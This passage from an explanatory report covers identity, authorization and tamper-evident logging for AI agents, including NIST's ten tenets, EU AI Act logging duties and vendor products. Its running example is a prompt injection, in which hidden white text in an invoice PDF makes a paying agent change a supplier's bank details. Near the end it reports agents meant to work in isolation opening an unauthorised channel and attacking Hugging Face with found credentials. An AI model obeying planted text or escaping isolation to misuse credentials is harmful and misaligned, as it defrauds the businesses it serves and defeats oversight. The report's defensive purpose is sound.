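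The parties should probably agree on all this before anything goes wrong. Li and Xia propose that each organisation attach signed statements to a shared description of the task. If the statements conflict, the record keeps both, and a person or institution the parties already recognise settles the dispute. Nobody has tested the proposal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a joint response plan and a duty to report incidents to the other participants. Such agreements seem realistic between a company and its payment firm, but much less so between a company and a stranger's agent.

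### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

An investigator would like the company to keep everything, but the people whose details appear in the prompts may want them deleted. Replacing names with codes only partly solves this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

Deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, avoids this by putting a hash of the content in the chain instead of the content. After a set period, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the entry, including the decision to allow or refuse the action. The chain still passes its checks, and the system logs the erasure as a new entry.

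Sardianos and colleagues also recommend keeping hashes for years, since they take up little space, and deleting the content sooner. A hash alone doesn't hide an account number, so the company could add a long random value before hashing and delete that value along with the content.

A hash can verify a surviving copy of a file but can't restore a lost one. Suppose the company deletes both the PDF and the reading agent's report after 30 days, and the real supplier complains on day 40. If someone else still has the PDF that arrived, the company can check it against the hash and find the white text. Nobody else has the report, so the company can prove that the reading agent sent one but can't find out whether it mentioned the new account. For payments, it would be safer to keep the reports until suppliers have had time to complain, and to suspend deletion as soon as one does.

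## Official guidance and use in practice

In 2026, several government agencies published guidance that recommends many of these practices. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for systems that identify and authorise agents. Booth wrote the post, dated 27 October, with Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

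### NIST's ten tenets

The tenets cover both company-run and consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains them as parts of one design. They fit fairly well under the three practices.

| Practice | What the tenets call for | What this could mean in the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Each agent is an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The payment log names both the paying agent and the clerk |
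| Short-lived scoped credentials | Access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People get involved when the stakes rise. What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try. | A 15-minute token covers the 12 approved payments, and the clerk confirms any new account |
| Causal telemetry | A tamper-evident trail records the agent's actions, and the agent can't alter it | The change to supplier 12's bank details stays in the log |

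A tamper-evident trail records less than causal telemetry does. It could prove that the paying agent changed the bank details at 14:31:54 and that nobody edited the entry afterwards, without linking the change to the PDF. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues did propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that systems can judge the risk of an action before allowing it. A ledger system with that information could block a change of bank details that originated in a stranger's invoice, and an investigator could use the same records later.

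According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy attack takes four of the protections together: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the payment run, delegation and least privilege would deny the paying agent permission to edit bank details. Policy separation would keep the rules outside the model, where the white text can't change them. Ordinary software would make the access decisions deterministically, applying those rules the same way every time, however persuasive the request.

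NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails are filters or instructions meant to keep a model's behaviour acceptable. Companies are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its setting, and the data and tools it can use. An agent that moves money would therefore need stricter controls than one that books meeting rooms.

### Where the standards fall short

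NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, and its August post gives some idea of the gaps. Companies can already use OAuth and SPIFFE to issue narrow, short-lived tokens that work with only one service. Carrying a person's limits through a chain of agents still depends partly on unfinished drafts, such as transaction tokens. NIST also mentions AuthZEN, a specification that gives software a standard way to check with a separate policy service whether to allow a request. With it, the company could keep its rules for the ledger and the invoice store in one place.

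The gaps are wider for consumers' agents. A shop has little or no control over the agent that a customer sends, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart. FIDO, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to users' identities, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

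Elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol, creates another security risk. It lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, which helps when an instruction is unclear, but an agent could also use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning to developers not to request sensitive information this way, but a dishonest developer could ignore it.

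### What NIST's project will produce

The tenets belong to a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes how it built them. Galluzzo told the Authenticate 2026 conference that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work, so this time it asked for comments first. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the centre received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

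More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than starting afresh. Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, argues for starting afresh in a comment under NIST's August post. It says that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, so anyone who deals with the agent has to trust that organisation, including its administrators and its handling of keys. It adds that the risks accumulate when agents from several organisations work together.

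This objection has some force between the company and the payment firm, because the payment firm can check the company's signature but not how carefully the company guards its keys. It matters less within the company, where one organisation runs all the systems. Replacing the standards would also mean waiting years for protections, most of which companies could have now, so adapting the existing standards seems the better choice for the payment run.

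The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, tried to extend its list of identity risks to cover agents but decided they needed a separate framework, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy. Kantara's finding doesn't show that OAuth or SPIFFE is the wrong foundation, because it concerns a framework for listing risks, not a protocol for issuing tokens.

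Booth and colleagues originally limited the project to agents that a company runs itself, where it has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Their suggested examples were agents for office work, security and software development, and they left out agents from untrusted sources. NIST has since added consumer uses.

The concept paper also lists two standards that could fill practical gaps:

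- **System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)** lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others. If the company retired the paying agent, SCIM could help remove its accounts from the ledger, the invoice store and the payment service together.
- **Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)** represents users, resources and rules as a graph, and can change permissions in response to events. For example, the paying agent could lose its permission to edit the ledger as soon as it received text from an outside document.

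The final product will be a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example implementations, architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory. NIST plans to hold demonstrations in company and consumer settings first. According to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre is still soliciting comments and reviews them as they arrive. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.

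In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, head of information security at the security company Trellix, called the government's efforts "barely starting." He would rather have the government amend existing rules to explain how they apply when an agent does the work. That could help a company sooner than a new framework, since its auditors already check compliance with the existing rules.

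### Agreement and open choices

Two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), back the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agents. Imprivata's *What recent government AI guidance signals for enterprise security* (2026) reads the guidance as a sign that identity and access will become the foundation of safe AI use in companies. Imprivata sells identity software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but NIST's tenets also support it.

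The agencies and NIST agree on the basic controls. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the website of the software company Permit.io, the joint guidance is that each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, an entry in a trusted registry and short-lived credentials. The post also makes Otsuka and colleagues' point that OAuth suits a single agent better than a chain of agents.

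In the payment run, the invoice store could accept the reading agent's token without any indication that the clerk wanted only this week's invoices. A company still has to choose how to pass the clerk's limits to the store, whether by exchanging tokens, adding restrictions to macaroons or using a gateway.

Companies that answered a separate NIST request for information broadly agreed with the agencies. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), they asked for unique credentials that others can verify, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. They also considered SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, the right foundation, though it doesn't yet cover agents fully. Their proposals differed on where an agent's identity should come from. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based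 on domains. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders", whom a company should check as it would its own staff and systems.

Domain names would suit the agent that visits a supplier's website, because the supplier could look up who runs the agent. They would be less help in telling apart the forty copies of the paying agent inside the company, which all belong to the same domain.

Several of the questions that Booth and colleagues asked in February also remain hard to answer. One is whether information about an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Another is how to control access to data that an agent combines. One supplier's prices may be harmless for a clerk to read, while a table of every supplier's prices is confidential. A company that lets the clerk open each invoice separately still has to decide whether the agent may give the clerk the table.

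### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider that develops such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

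An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, so these articles would not require the company in the payment run to keep its traces. Six months would still be a sensible minimum, because it gives a supplier time to notice a missing payment.

The Act is also fairly general about what a log must contain. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but Article 12 doesn't require them to link each action to its cause. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A comparable list for agents that make payments could include the principal, the token and the sources of the model's input text.

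### What companies can buy

By November 2026, companies could choose from a range of products for agent identity. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) lists 16, of which two are open source or have an open-source edition. Two of the commercial ones deal with problems that arise when an agent runs on the clerk's laptop:

- **Aembit** keeps the credentials for other services away from the agent. Since 6 October it has also covered personal agents that work for employees, giving each its own identity tied to the employee and short-lived credentials. The company could revoke the agent's access without locking out the clerk.
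- **BeyondTrust** finds agents and tool servers on people's computers and distinguishes an agent's actions from the user's. It checks actions such as opening a credential file or running a risky command before they happen, and can ask a person to approve them.

The index checks each entry against the supplier's website or another public source, which confirms what the supplier claims the product does but not how well it works. It lists its own laboratory tests of both products as pending. The market is also unsettled. Astrix Security, also in the index, has been bought and no longer sells new licences for its product separately.

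Some companies build their own systems. Uber gave its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at every hop, so the credential lists every actor from the person to the tool. A similar arrangement would let the invoice store identify the clerk, the paying agent and the reading agent. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* cites Uber as proof that the design works, but adds that most companies will never have the engineers to build it.

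Okta sells a product, Okta for AI Agents, meant to save companies from building their own identity system for agents. Okta has an obvious commercial interest, but it makes a good point about standards. An agent's identity is useful only to the extent that other companies' services recognise it, so even an excellent internal system may lose track of the chain of actors when an agent uses an outside service, such as a payment firm's.

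### How far practice lags behind

The available surveys suggest that many companies have yet to adopt basic identity controls for agents. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations that ran agents on shared keys outnumbered those that treated agents as identities in their own right by more than two to one. IT Brew reports that a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one incident involving an agent, with consequences including exposed data, disruption and financial losses. That figure doesn't separate out incidents involving a shared or overpowered credential, so we can't tell from it how many incidents better identity controls would have prevented. Many of the companies that publish on this subject also sell identity products and benefit from alarming results.

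Part of the problem is how easy agents are to create. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says someone can create an agent in under a minute and connect it to business applications. Companies usually have a procedure for giving employees access when they join and removing it when they leave, but he says a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system, so the company may not know the agent exists.

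Agents that run on employees' own computers make this harder. NIST notes that many developers prefer this setup because it is convenient, but it leaves the company without a complete central registry and encourages people to store permanent keys in local files.

An unregistered agent can leave working credentials behind when its owner stops using it. Kantara's group lists such orphaned identities among the main risks, along with "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its level of trust stays the same. John Fiske, who chairs the group, considers agents that pose as human users one of the biggest risks, and cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of such risks already emerging. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up an unauthorised communication channel, according to an investigation by METR, and about 700 of them later took part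 in the attack. Biometric Update reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared information about how to get in.

Registering the 1,200 agents would not have stopped them from using someone else's credentials. Shorter credential lifetimes might have helped, depending on how old the credentials were. But once one agent had found a working credential, hundreds of others could use it within minutes.

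Older applications also slow adoption. Desai points out that their service accounts often have broad access because the designers expected each program to follow a fixed process. An agent connected to such an account gets all of that access. Putting a gateway in front of each old service would help, but companies would have to build the gateways and write rules for them.

Companies also have to decide which standards to build on while several competing drafts for recording chains of agents are unfinished. A company that adopts one early may have to rebuild its system if the payment firm chooses another. It can avoid much of that risk by starting with measures that don't depend on the drafts, such as giving each agent its own credential and replacing permanent keys.

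The law gives companies little certainty about who will pay when an agent makes a mistake. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the Authenticate conference that legal protection against agents making fraudulent online purchases comes from credit card rules. Those rules would be little help to the company in the payment run if it had paid the attacker by bank transfer. Courts have long experience with people who act for others, such as estate agents, but the law in that area assumes a human representative. Biometric Update reports that Rinearson welcomed the industry's work on evidence and thought that lasting trust would also need regulation.
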